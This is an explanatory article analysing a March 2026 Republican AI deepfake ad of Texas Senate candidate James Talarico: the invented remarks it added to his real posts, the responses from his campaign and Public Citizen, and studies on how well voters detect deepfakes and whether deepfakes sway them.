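# Reactions to the Republican deepfake ad of James Talarico, March 2026

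## The ad and the Senate race it was made for

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, posted an 85-second online attack ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for US Senate in Texas, appears to read his old social media posts aloud and admire them. Talarico never filmed the ad, which the NRSC made with artificial intelligence. It is a deepfake, meaning AI-made video or audio that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Talarico's campaign, other Democrats, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and some commentators objected. Much of the argument depends on which parts of the video came from Talarico and which the NRSC supplied.

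### The race in March 2026

Talarico was 36, a state representative from Austin and a former public school teacher who was training to become a Presbyterian minister. He often used the Bible to argue for progressive policies. In *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani*, Cooper (2026) recounted for the Associated Press that few people outside his district knew him until long podcast interviews and frequent online posts brought him a national following. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that he won the Democratic primary on March 3, beating Jasmine Crockett, a US representative from Dallas, by 53% to 45%.

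Democrats start well behind in statewide races in Texas. The party last won one in 1994, according to Axios' *James Talarico wins Democratic nomination for U.S. Senate in Texas* (2026), and Donald Trump carried the state by nearly 14 points.

National Republicans were nervous, mostly about their own primary. John Cornyn, the sitting senator and the NRSC's choice, had failed to win a majority on March 3 and faced a runoff on May 26 against Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, whose career had survived allegations of corruption and infidelity. Axios' *Texas warning signs* (2026) described the party's fear that Paxton would lose in November, or at least force it to spend money on a safe state. Trump had not endorsed anyone. Republican leaders in Washington were pleading with him to back Cornyn, according to the first report of the ad, the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s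 words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). He chose Paxton in May, and Paxton won the runoff easily, as PBS's *Live Results* (2026) recorded. The NRSC released the ad before Republicans had a nominee, but an attack on Talarico would be useful to whichever candidate won the runoff.

Republicans had already used Talarico's posts against him before the NRSC added a deepfake of his face and voice on March 11. Fox News ran a story on one of the posts in September 2025, soon after he entered the race, with a hostile quote from the NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez. Within days of his primary win, Republicans spread his old remarks across social media. Chris LaCivita, a consultant working for a pro-Cornyn super PAC, called the post Fox had covered "great ad copy".

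In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), an NRSC spokesperson told Axios that the committee used AI to make ads, analyze data and find small donors. By mid-April it had produced more than half a dozen AI spots against Democrats. Republicans told Axios they made such ads because they are cheaper and easier to produce than ordinary commercials.

### The ad, post by post

The NRSC published a transcript with its press release. A narrator first announces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets". Then, as Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes it, Talarico appears to stand beaming in front of a Texas flag. He says, "Oh I remember this one," and reads, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." A second voice whispers "white men", and the fake Talarico answers, "So true, so true."

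The real Talarico wrote that sentence in March 2021, after a gunman killed eight people at three spas in Atlanta. Fox News and Michael Karlis of the San Antonio Current both quoted the start of the post, in which Talarico listed the victims of three mass shootings: Black churchgoers, Mexican Americans at a store and Asian Americans at a spa. The NRSC cut those lines. It also left out the next post in the thread. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), that post linked to a news article about a report from the Department of Homeland Security, which had found during Trump's first term that white supremacist extremists were the country's deadliest domestic terror threat. Talarico's phrase "radicalized white men" covers a wider group than white supremacist extremists, but readers of the thread, unlike viewers of the ad, could see where his claim came from.

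The two-word whisper repeats the noun without its adjective, and the fake Talarico says "so true" immediately afterward, so he seems to agree with the shortened version. The NRSC also dropped the adjective in its press release, accusing Talarico of "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country", which he had not written.

The line "Oh I love this one too!" introduces a 2021 post on pronouns. In it, Talarico wrote that the Texas Capitol could be hostile to transgender people and that his office was the first there to put pronouns on its official business cards, as a small sign of welcome. This is the ad's fairest excerpt because it includes his reason as well as the part the NRSC expected voters to dislike.

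The third post follows the remark "Oh this one is touching." In it Talarico complains that Christians kept using scripture to justify bullying trans children, and reports his reply that "in my faith, God is non-binary". The second voice adds "#txlege", a hashtag for the Texas Legislature. The post concerns a 2021 debate in the Texas House on a bill to make school students play on sports teams matching their biological sex. Speaking against the bill, Talarico cited the Book of Genesis and said God was "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between". He has since called the nonbinary line deliberately provocative and said his point was that God is beyond gender. That explanation may not make the theology more appealing to a voter, but he was arguing about a particular bill, and the ad doesn't mention one.

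The ad then returns to the Atlanta thread without signaling the change. "There but for the grace of God go I," the fake Talarico reads, adding that as a white man he is "susceptible to the same radicalization". In the original, "the same" referred to the gunmen, but the ad has placed two posts about transgender people in between, so the phrase has nothing nearby to refer to. Talarico's admission that he might have gone the same way, had he not learned about equality and inclusion when young, comes across as guilt simply about being white. The excerpt ends by saying that "not every young white boy is so lucky". The second voice picks out the words "White boy", and the fake Talarico congratulates himself with "Should have been a preacher", although the real Talarico was studying for the ministry.

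The ad left out a part of the thread that would have softened the picture, in which Talarico blamed online platforms whose algorithms lead young people from memes to white nationalist propaganda. It also left out material that could have hurt him, his promises of bills to teach diversity, equity and inclusion explicitly in schools and to make larger school districts hire an officer for it. Governor Greg Abbott was already attacking him for those "crazy DEI mandates", and the NRSC could have used them without inventing anything.

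The ad introduces its oldest item with "Oh and best for last!" It dates from 2013, when Talarico was in his early twenties. He wrote that a video had reminded him of the March for Women's Lives, a 2004 Planned Parenthood event where he had been the only teenage boy. The narrator then says the dramatic reading is over.

### What the NRSC changed and what it made up

PolitiFact (2026) and Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), an article hostile to the ad, both confirmed that the posts are genuine. The NRSC chose five excerpts, removed the lines about the shootings, split one thread in two and laid a second voice over the result. Political ads have long edited opponents' words this way, and the NRSC could have done all of it with screenshots.

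The NRSC fabricated the face, the voice, the smile and six remarks that link the posts. By a count of the transcript, these remarks make up 30 of the about 170 words the fake Talarico speaks. CNN's Daniel Dale wrote in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that there is no evidence the real Talarico ever made such remarks.

The only new information in the ad's 30 words of invented commentary is how Talarico regards these posts today, and it is wrong. Some of the words, such as "Oh I remember this one," would mislead nobody about anything important. Talarico had not disowned the posts, so a defender of the ad could also say that "so true" is roughly what he thought. But the fake Talarico delights in the phrasing, which the real one had backed away from. In an interview with The New York Times after the primary, quoted by The Texas Tribune, he said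 that he still held the principles behind the remarks, including racial equality and the dignity of trans people, and then added, "But I probably would have said them differently."

The NRSC's publicity also mentioned a subject that the ad does not cover. Its regional press secretary, Samantha Cantrell, said voters would reject Talarico's "extreme statements praising transgenderism, twisting Christian beliefs, and advocating for open borders". The first two phrases are her descriptions of posts in the ad, but the transcript contains no post about the border or immigration, and Dale's list of the ad's subjects includes neither. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, and Common Dreams, a progressive one, still presented Cantrell's words as the NRSC's description of what the fake Talarico reads out.

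"Open borders" is also a poor summary of what Talarico had said elsewhere. His standard line during the campaign was that the border should be like a front porch, with a welcome mat out front "and a lock on the door". Cooper found conservatives sharing a clip that ended before he mentioned the lock. Talarico condemned the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and favored a path to legal status for some unauthorized migrants. He also wanted ports of entry to be better at detecting threats and immigration agents to prioritize deporting criminals. Republicans could fairly attack this position as liberal, but it assumes that the government enforces the border.

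### "These are Talarico's real words"

The NRSC argued that it had only turned Talarico's statements into video. It said in its press release that AI had helped "to visualize Talarico reading his own words". A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale, "These are Talarico's real words … all we have done is visualize them for voters". The source added that the ad stayed within legal and ethical limits, and called AI a "consistently effective" way to draw attention to what opponents have said. Rodriguez said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words".

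The "All we have done" defence is mostly sound for the five posts, but it is false for the invented commentary, which includes 30 words that nobody has traced to Talarico. The NRSC did not try to apply the defence to that commentary, and the source had no comment when Dale asked about the added remarks.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who specializes in digital forensics, had an objection that would apply even without those 30 words. Even if the tweets are real, he told Dale, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently and can reasonably be categorized as deceptive". This was an expert's judgement, given in an email with no experiment behind it, but there is a plausible reason to believe it. An old post normally comes with a date, whereas a man talking cheerfully into a camera seems to be speaking now and by choice. Nobody in the transcript says when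 Talarico wrote any of the posts. A viewer might guess from "I remember this one" that they are old, but not that the last of them was 13 years old.

The narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading" but doesn't say who is performing. The phrase could count in the NRSC's favor, since it tells viewers they are watching a performance. But people expect an actor or a comedian to give a dramatic reading of somebody else's tweets. In the ad, the reader looks and sounds like Talarico, who wrote the tweets, and apart from a small "AI generated" label in the corner, viewers have little reason to think he is anyone else.

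Five months earlier, the NRSC's defense of another deepfake gave a reason to think that video adds something to text. On October 17, 2025, during a government shutdown, the committee released a 30-second deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Schumer had told the politics site Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us", and the site had published the remark only as text. Rodriguez defended that ad in nearly the same terms as the Talarico ad ("These are Chuck Schumer's own words"), but also told NPR, in a report carried by WUFT as *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is". The printed quotation could not show pride, so the NRSC had to manufacture it. The ad closes on an AI-generated close-up of Schumer with a wide grin, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Farid replied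 at the time that the committee could have put the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do, an option it also had with Talarico's posts.

The Schumer ad had also caused alarm, including among reporters at right-leaning publications. Jon Levine of the Washington Free Beacon wrote of standing at "the doorstep of a terrifying new world". The March ad went further because, according to Dale, it was the first NRSC video in which a phony candidate talked so realistically for so long. The transcripts support this. In the NRSC's transcript of the October ad, the fake Schumer speaks one six-word line, twice, and real news footage and other people's voices fill much of the rest. The fake Talarico is the only speaker for almost all of his ad, and some of what he says is invented, whereas everything the fake Schumer says is a real quotation. Unlike Schumer, Talarico was also on the ballot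 that year.

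## How Talarico's campaign responded

In the statements that the Washington Examiner and CNN published in March, Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, said almost nothing about the ad's content. He did not make the obvious complaint that Talarico had never said "so true", or any of the other invented commentary, about his old posts. The campaign objected to AI more strongly in later months, as other groups and then Talarico's opponent made their own deepfakes.

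### Two statements in March

Ennis first replied on the evening of March 11, in the Washington Examiner story that broke the news of the ad. He said that John Cornyn, Ken Paxton "and the billionaires who prop them up" were scared of Talarico because his campaign was building a movement to "take power back for working people". He added that while they "lob stale attacks to mislead Texans", the campaign was uniting the people of Texas to win in November. He did not mention that the ad was a deepfake, or even that it was a video.

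In a text message to CNN's Dale, Ennis again called the Republican candidates "scared of James Talarico" and closed with the same promise to unite Texans. He changed the accusation, however, saying that the opponents "spend their time making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans".

The change matters because calling an attack "stale" concedes that there is something real behind it, which voters have heard before. "Deepfake" is a charge of fabrication, and a voter who saw only the CNN statement could have thought that Republicans had made up the posts as well as the performance. Ennis did not claim that, but he also did not distinguish the real posts from the fake remarks, which would have made his charge more precise and harder to rebut.

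Ennis may not have seen the video when he replied to the Examiner, which had it before anyone else. He also used a stock answer. That same week, the New York Post had reported that Talarico's state House campaign gave $2,500 in 2020 to an Austin group that wanted to move police money into social programs. Ennis's reply to that story, which The Texas Tribune quoted, used the same phrase about Cornyn, Paxton and their billionaires. But it also included a direct denial, saying Talarico "does not support defunding the police" and had voted for billions in police funding. Ennis could not similarly deny the five posts in the March ad, because Talarico had written them.

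Both statements blamed the wrong people. The NRSC made the ad, and it wanted Paxton to lose the runoff. Paxton's and Cornyn's campaigns had both put out AI fakes during the Republican primary, as Dale noted. Paxton's showed Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn's showed another Republican, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian as a "show dog". Ennis could therefore truthfully say that they made deepfakes, but blaming them for this one was careless in a sentence about misleading Texans. He presumably named them because one of them, unlike the NRSC, would be on the ballot in November.

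### What the campaign said about the old posts

When the Texas Tribune asked about the posts themselves, the campaign gave it less of a response than it gave CNN. The campaign declined an interview, would not answer questions, and pointed the paper to Talarico's victory speech, given eight days before the ad came out, in which he said of the powerful, "They're going to throw everything they have at us." That prediction could be a reply to any attack, true or false, and does not address whether this one was fair.

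Talarico had said more about the posts than his campaign did. In February he defended "God is nonbinary" in a statement to the Tribune, citing Paul's letter to the Galatians ("there is neither male nor female") and telling anyone with a problem to "take it up with the Apostle Paul". By mid-March, counting an interview with The New York Times after the primary, he had explained one of the posts and stood by the substance of the others, though he expressed some regret about the wording. Neither he nor Ennis disputed any of the posts in these replies.

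Matt Angle, a Democratic strategist in Texas, told the Tribune that Republicans needed a constant culture war to stop the election from being about insurance premiums, utility costs and low wages. If Angle was right, a long defense of a 2021 thread on race and terrorism, however good, would have given the NRSC the argument it wanted.

In May, Talarico went well beyond wishing he had phrased things differently. The day after Paxton won the runoff, CBS News' *James Talarico responds to GOP attacks over past remark* (2026) carried an interview in which he said, "There are some statements that I've made that I certainly regret." In another clip from that month, which the media service Grabien transcribed, he said he would be "the first to admit that I missed the mark" on some of them. His regret also makes the fake Talarico's delight in the posts look worse in hindsight.

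When CBS's Ed O'Keefe asked about his remark that God is nonbinary, Talarico defended it instead of apologizing and cited Paul again, according to Grabien's *James Talarico Doubles on His God Is ‘Non-Binary’ Comment*. He then talked about Texans "being picked on" by powerful politicians, a point similar to his original reason for speaking against the 2021 bill.

In May, two and a half months after the ad, Talarico complained that Paxton was "intentionally clipping my cringey comments to distract from his career of corruption". Clipping, or selectively editing what someone said, fairly describes what the NRSC did to the Atlanta thread, but not the remarks it invented for the fake Talarico. Talarico was still treating his old words as the problem to manage, and in an interview he could at least give the context the ad had left out.

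### Whether to answer a deepfake at all

The campaign had reasons to say little. In *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache*, a report for the political site The Bulwark, Egan and Stein (2026) describe the choice it faced in June, when a pro-Trump group called Citizens for Sanity released a deepfake of Talarico singing about transgender children. Condemning the ad forcefully, or even threatening to sue, risked a Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. But if the campaign ignored the ad, trusting that voters would not see it or would dismiss it, the ad might spread with nobody contradicting it.

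Talarico's campaign had faced the same choice in March, when the NRSC stood to gain from a loud response. Dale observed that the committee saw little downside in deepfakes, because even outrage and critical coverage bring more attention to an ad and its message.

A campaign can also answer quietly, by giving a sentence to a reporter who is already writing the story. That adds almost nothing to the ad's audience, while a post to Talarico's own large following with the video attached would have added a great deal. Ennis's March statements were the quiet kind, and neither repeated a word of the ad. Talarico was less cautious with real footage. According to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, he reposted a clip of himself that Senate Republicans had circulated, adding "I approve this message".

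The March ad was also awkward to denounce. If Ennis had called it fake, the NRSC could have repeated what it was already telling reporters, that the posts were real, and the argument would then have been about the posts. This is probably the best justification for the campaign's brief response, but it does not explain why Ennis ignored the invented commentary, the one part of the ad for which the NRSC had no answer.

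Exposing a fake may not undo its effect. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine who studies knowledge and belief, told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who see a public figure saying something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result", even when they recognize the video as synthetic. O'Connor was giving an expert opinion, not reporting a test of any Talarico ad. If O'Connor is right, a campaign has to give voters some other impression of the candidate as well as tell them the video is AI.

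Other targets did take legal steps. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a cease-and-desist letter from Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate in Wisconsin, to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden. Van Orden had posted a deepfake of Cooke saying she wanted to take advantage of "as much corruption as possible". He responded to the letter with an AI-generated duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist", a clear example of the Streisand risk. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint in September over AI ads by Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. Patrick's campaign later took the ads down, although Walker does not say that the complaint was the reason.

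Walker mentions Talarico as a target of deepfakes but reports no legal action by him. The state's deepfake law would have given him little basis for threatening the NRSC in March, because it applies only in the last 30 days before an election.

Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, that candidates would have to spend more time responding to false narratives when they should be getting their own message out. For months, Talarico's campaign did not spend its advertising money on such responses. Its first "major" ad of the general election, according to MS NOW's *James Talarico has a new ad* (2026), was about the cost of living and showed him leaving a store with a bag of groceries. It came out in late June, just after the singing deepfake. His first negative television ad, at the end of August,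 attacked Paxton over allegations of corruption, The Texas Tribune reported.

### From "stale attacks" to "words in my mouth"

In a statement to PolitiFact on June 17, answering questions about the Citizens for Sanity ads, Ennis said that Paxton and "special interests in DC" could not rely on facts, so they were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI to fuel their misleading attacks". Paxton had not made those ads either, though "special interests" could include the group that had.

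The word "likeness" was new. Objecting to the use of Talarico's face and voice was better than any objection Ennis had made in March, because it holds even if every word is accurate. Farid had already argued this about the March ad.

The June statement did not correct any particular claim. In the lyrics, the fake Talarico listed "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favorite things. Tuquero pointed out that Talarico had said in a June 8 interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

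In September Paxton's own campaign released a deepfake of Talarico reading from a rewritten Bible. This time Ennis named the people responsible, telling the San Antonio Current that "Ken Paxton and his billionaire backers" were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth". Talarico used the same phrase in a CBS News interview and accused Paxton of "lying to the people of Texas".

The charge that Paxton put words in Talarico's mouth was only partly right. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* for FactCheck.org, found that the AI Talarico repeated several statements the real one had made about religion and gender identity, some of them without their context. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) found that Paxton's campaign had also altered some of Talarico's wording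 and joined the fragments into a speech he never gave. The charge would have applied fully to the invented commentary in the March ad.

Talarico also told CBS that he would not use AI in his political advertising. "Every ad that we put out is made by human beings," he said. Other Democrats were using AI in less visible ways, such as drafting fundraising emails, which his promise did not rule out.

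### The autumn television ads

Talarico had released an ad responding to the deepfakes by October 2, when the Substack account Raw America (2026) was urging readers to share it. In the ad, as Shuham (2026) described it in the Washington Post article *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, Talarico walks through a dim warehouse among rows of televisions playing the Republican attack ads. "No, I'm not a member of the Chinese Communist Party," he tells the camera. "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids." He says Paxton and his allies are using the AI ads to lie about Talarico's record, and that he doesn't need AI himself because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough".

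In March the campaign would not describe the NRSC's video, but now it was paying to put Republican deepfakes on screen. It probably changed its approach because many more people had already seen the attacks. Replying to an ad with a modest online audience can bring it more viewers, a risk known as the Streisand effect. But *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico* (Legum, 2026) reports that $37 million was spent on ads attacking Talarico over trans issues between September 6 and October 1. More than $30 million of it came from a single super PAC, mostly for broadcast television. Some of those ads may not have been deepfakes, but Texans who watched television had very likely seen the message, so Talarico lost little by showing it again on his own terms.

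Talarico also had a false claim to deny, because several of the ads in Legum's count said that he supported taxpayer-funded sex changes for children. He had never voted for that and publicly backed a national ban on such procedures, so "No, I don't" was a true and complete answer. The same answer would not have worked against the March ad, because an honest reply to most of its script required him to acknowledge that he wrote the words and explain why. Neither denial that Shuham quotes covers what Talarico had said about God, race or pronouns, and his answers in May on those subjects still stood.

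In another ad, Talarico accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for the construction of data centers, with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI". The disclaimer was meant to make the use of AI count against Paxton, not to rebut anything, on an issue where Talarico was already on the offensive. The Texas Tribune called data centers a flashpoint in the race, and Talarico had released his plan for them more than a month before Paxton did. When Paxton's plan came out in August, X put a "Made with AI" tag on his graphic explaining it, and Talarico called him out, according to the San Antonio Current's *James Talarico calls out Ken Paxton for data center plan*.

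Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton's deepfake was an unnecessary risk. She told Axios that distrust of AI seemed to be the one thing left and right shared, and that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotes on their own. Democratic consultants were weighing a similar risk in their own side's ads. Valentina Perez of the ad firm GMMB told Shuham that the firm advises clients to consider whether obvious AI use would undercut an ad's message, as it surely would in an ad against data centers.

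## Public Citizen's claim that voters cannot tell

Talarico's campaign said little about the deepfake, but the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen attacked it on the day it appeared. In *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the ad "a disgrace". He argued that political deepfakes are "a profound threat to our democracy" because voters have "no realistic way" to understand that they are watching a fake, and that the NRSC should therefore take the video down immediately. He also dismissed the ad's "AI generated" label as all but invisible. His argument depends on this point, because a label that people could read would give them a realistic way to know.

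There is no sign that the NRSC complied. Its press release still linked to the video five days later. In June, PolitiFact listed the ad among its sources as "Talarico Tweets" and did not mention any removal.

Weissman did not mention the invented commentary. His reasoning would apply equally to a deepfake that only read out the five posts, so his objection is broader than a complaint about false quotation. It is also harder to prove, because it depends on whether voters can recognize a deepfake and what happens when they don't.

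Public Citizen had made much the same claim in 2023, when it petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. An FEC document quotes the group as especially concerned about a "blockbuster deepfake video" that spreads shortly before Election Day and leaves voters with "no ability" to determine that its claims are fraudulent. The March ad was a milder case because it came out nearly eight months before the election, which gave reporters plenty of time to expose it, and because its most damaging lines were things Talarico had really written.

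### How realistic the ad was

Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor, largely agreed with Weissman about the ad's realism. He told Dale that the face and voice were "very good" and that the result was "hyper-realistic" apart from "a slight misalignment between audio and video". He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake.

The word "immediately" makes this claim more careful than Weissman's. Some viewers who don't notice that the video is fake in the first few seconds will notice later. Others will see that the NRSC posted it and wonder why Talarico would appear in a Republican ad.

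The mismatch between sound and picture might also have put some people off. For *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues showed 365 American adults a seven-and-a-half-minute educational video about viruses, either as filmed or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the deepfakes made the message less credible. But they ran this test in 2023, with a crude face pasted over an unknown presenter's, and the flaws in the March ad were much less noticeable.

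### How often people spot a fake

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report the recent experiment that comes closest to the ad. They used seven current video generators to make clips, each showing one person speaking in public, such as an official at a podium or someone talking to a camera. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged muted five-second clips as real or fake. The researchers did not tell the volunteers that half the clips in each session were fake.

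The volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes and took the rest for real. They did much better on fakes from two other collections, made mostly by swapping or animating a face, catching 74.5% and 69.8%. They recognized 76% of the real videos.

Shykula and colleagues describe the result as barely above chance because a coin toss would catch 50% of fakes, but the volunteers did better than that comparison implies.

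Participants leaned toward answering "real" and called only 24% of the genuine clips fake. If the AI clips had looked no different to them, they would have called about 24% of those fake too, but they called more than twice that share fake. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right about 64% of the time.

Accuracy varied widely with the software. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine but only 25.2% from one version of LTX 2.3, about the rate at which they mistook real footage for fake. They had particular trouble when the program started from a still frame of a real person, with a pooled catch rate of 35% for the three programs tested that way. At that rate, about 650 viewers in 1,000 would be fooled. A campaign faking a named opponent would probably start from a photograph, so the estimate of 474 may be too low.

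However, the muted clips gave viewers fewer clues than the ad did. The ad lasts 85 seconds, and the one flaw Farid described is a mismatch between the sound and the picture, which nobody can notice in a silent clip.

Detection software would not have reliably helped a suspicious voter either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine leading deepfake detectors on the same collection. The best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, although retraining it on newer fakes improved its score for several of the generators.

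Earlier results were mixed. Shykula and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, which pooled 56 studies and put human accuracy near chance. But in the video studies that *Is this real?* reviews, accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of deepfakes and recognized 79% of real videos, but the fakes were older, well-known ones. Participants were equally confident about both, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy on fake videos, but from only 24 people, who judged whether the speaker was the person named.

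All of these experiments asked people to look for fakes, which a voter scrolling through X is not doing. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, avoided this problem by hiding the purpose of their study at Utah Valley University. They told 632 Americans that the study was about how people form opinions from short videos, then showed each of them a real or AI-generated speaker arguing for or against a fictional housing measure. They revealed only afterward that the video might be a deepfake, and asked participants whether they thought it was.

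Of the people who watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real, and the rest were unsure. Only about half of those who watched a genuine video called it authentic, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If the two groups were the same size, the study's totals imply that about 22% of the people who saw a genuine video called it a deepfake, compared with 16.4% of those who saw a deepfake.

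This is the best evidence for Weissman's claim that voters have "no realistic way" to tell. People who said they were very familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who said they knew nothing about them, and Democrats, Republicans and independents did about equally badly. But participants could answer "unsure", so fewer of them identified the fake than would have if they had been forced to choose. The speaker was also a stranger arguing about an invented policy, so participants could not compare the face with one they knew or look the story up.

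Voices are a little easier to judge. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports one of the larger tests, in which 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of cloned voices and 67.4% of real ones, where guessing would give 50%. A separate group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They answered "same" about 80% of the time when a real voice was paired with its clone. They rarely did so for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same" out of habit.

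Listeners were better at telling real voices from clones when the clips were longer. That should have helped viewers of the March ad, since the clips in the experiment averaged only about five seconds. Researchers call fakes "hyperrealistic" when people judge them more human than real humans, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloned voices have not reached that point. Farid presumably meant only that the ad looked and sounded very real.

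Weissman was right that a large share of voters could mistake the ad for real footage, but saying they had "no realistic way" to tell is too strong. The DF26 volunteers saw only five silent seconds with no context, and could still tell the new fakes from real videos to some extent. Voters also had the name of the account that posted the ad, the odd premise of a candidate admiring his own tweets in his opponents' ad, and news coverage that called it a deepfake from the first day. Someone who saw a reposted excerpt without any of this would find it much harder to tell.

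### Whether fooling people changes their minds

Many specialists share Weissman's alarm. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts gave deepfake video in politics an average threat rating of 6.31 out of 7, the highest for any medium in any field they considered. These ratings are opinions, though, and experiments on voters have had less dramatic results. A viewer can believe a video and still not care about it, or may already dislike the person it shows.

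Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether fake video deceives people more than other fake media do. In the fall of 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a page resembling a Facebook feed, with real news about the Democratic presidential primary. For some participants they added an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack ad or no fake news.

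The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or the attack ad did.

The comparison with the attack ad matters most here because the NRSC could have made an ordinary ad from screenshots of the same posts. If the Warren result carries over, the deepfake was little more persuasive than such an ad would have been. The result also weakens Weissman's argument, because voters' failure to recognize a fake cannot make deepfakes a special threat to democracy if a false headline fools just as many people and hurts the candidate just as much. The finding suggests that most of the harm comes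 from the lie rather than the medium, but deepfakes are still a concern, since more than 40% of people believed in a scandal that never happened.

Barari and colleagues worked with a professional actor and industry partners, but they used 2020 technology. A later Irish experiment suggests that quality matters. Gillian Murphy and colleagues had an undergraduate make fake stories about two politicians and showed them to 443 people (described in Hedrih 2025, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*). When the story was plain text, 6% of participants falsely remembered the event. This rose to 14% with the student's homemade audio or video and to 25% with a deepfake from a paid service.

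The effect on voting intentions was inconsistent. The paid-service deepfake of Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 23%, but an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. Fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect. Video did not consistently harm its targets more than text did, and better visuals did not reliably increase the damage.

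A deepfake can also damage a politician's reputation even when viewers doubt it is real. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. American participants watched either a genuine political address or a fake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch fake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an anti-immigrant speech. Most people found the fakes hard to believe, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

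This supports O'Connor's point that bad feelings can outlast the discovery that a video is synthetic. Weissman's argument overlooks this kind of harm, since even a perfect ability to spot fakes would not have protected Pelosi. But the damage had largely faded by the end of the week. If the March ad's effect faded as fast, a single viewing would be unlikely to lose Talarico a vote in November. Repeated viewings might, since a second viewing deepened the damage among the Americans, and Republicans went on to make many more ads on the same themes.

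The Pelosi fake hurt her most among her own supporters, who saw her apparently betray what she stood for. The March ad could not easily have the same effect, because Talarico's supporters would not have been shocked to hear him defend transgender people, which he had done in public for years.

In the Utah study, people's answers changed by similar amounts after videos of real and AI speakers, but the study did not find that either kind won many people over. Amacher and colleagues report that deepfakes influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media". They measured influence by asking how people would vote on the housing measure before and after the video, then taking the size of the change regardless of its direction. Someone who turned against the measure after watching a video in favor of it would count as influenced, as would someone who simply answered a little differently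 the second time. The study had no group that watched no video, which would have shown how much answers drift on their own.

Together, these experiments do not support taking the ad down for the reason Weissman gave. Democracies tolerate attack ads, and deepfakes have not consistently done more damage than other ways of making the same attack. The invented commentary, which Weissman left out, is a better reason for removal because the objection to it would hold even if every viewer knew the video was AI-generated.

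### The danger to real footage

Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, was more concerned that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake than that people will be "duped by something that is AI generated". He told Axios this after Paxton's campaign released its own deepfake of Talarico. He also thought that people may care less about what is true as they see more artificial media.

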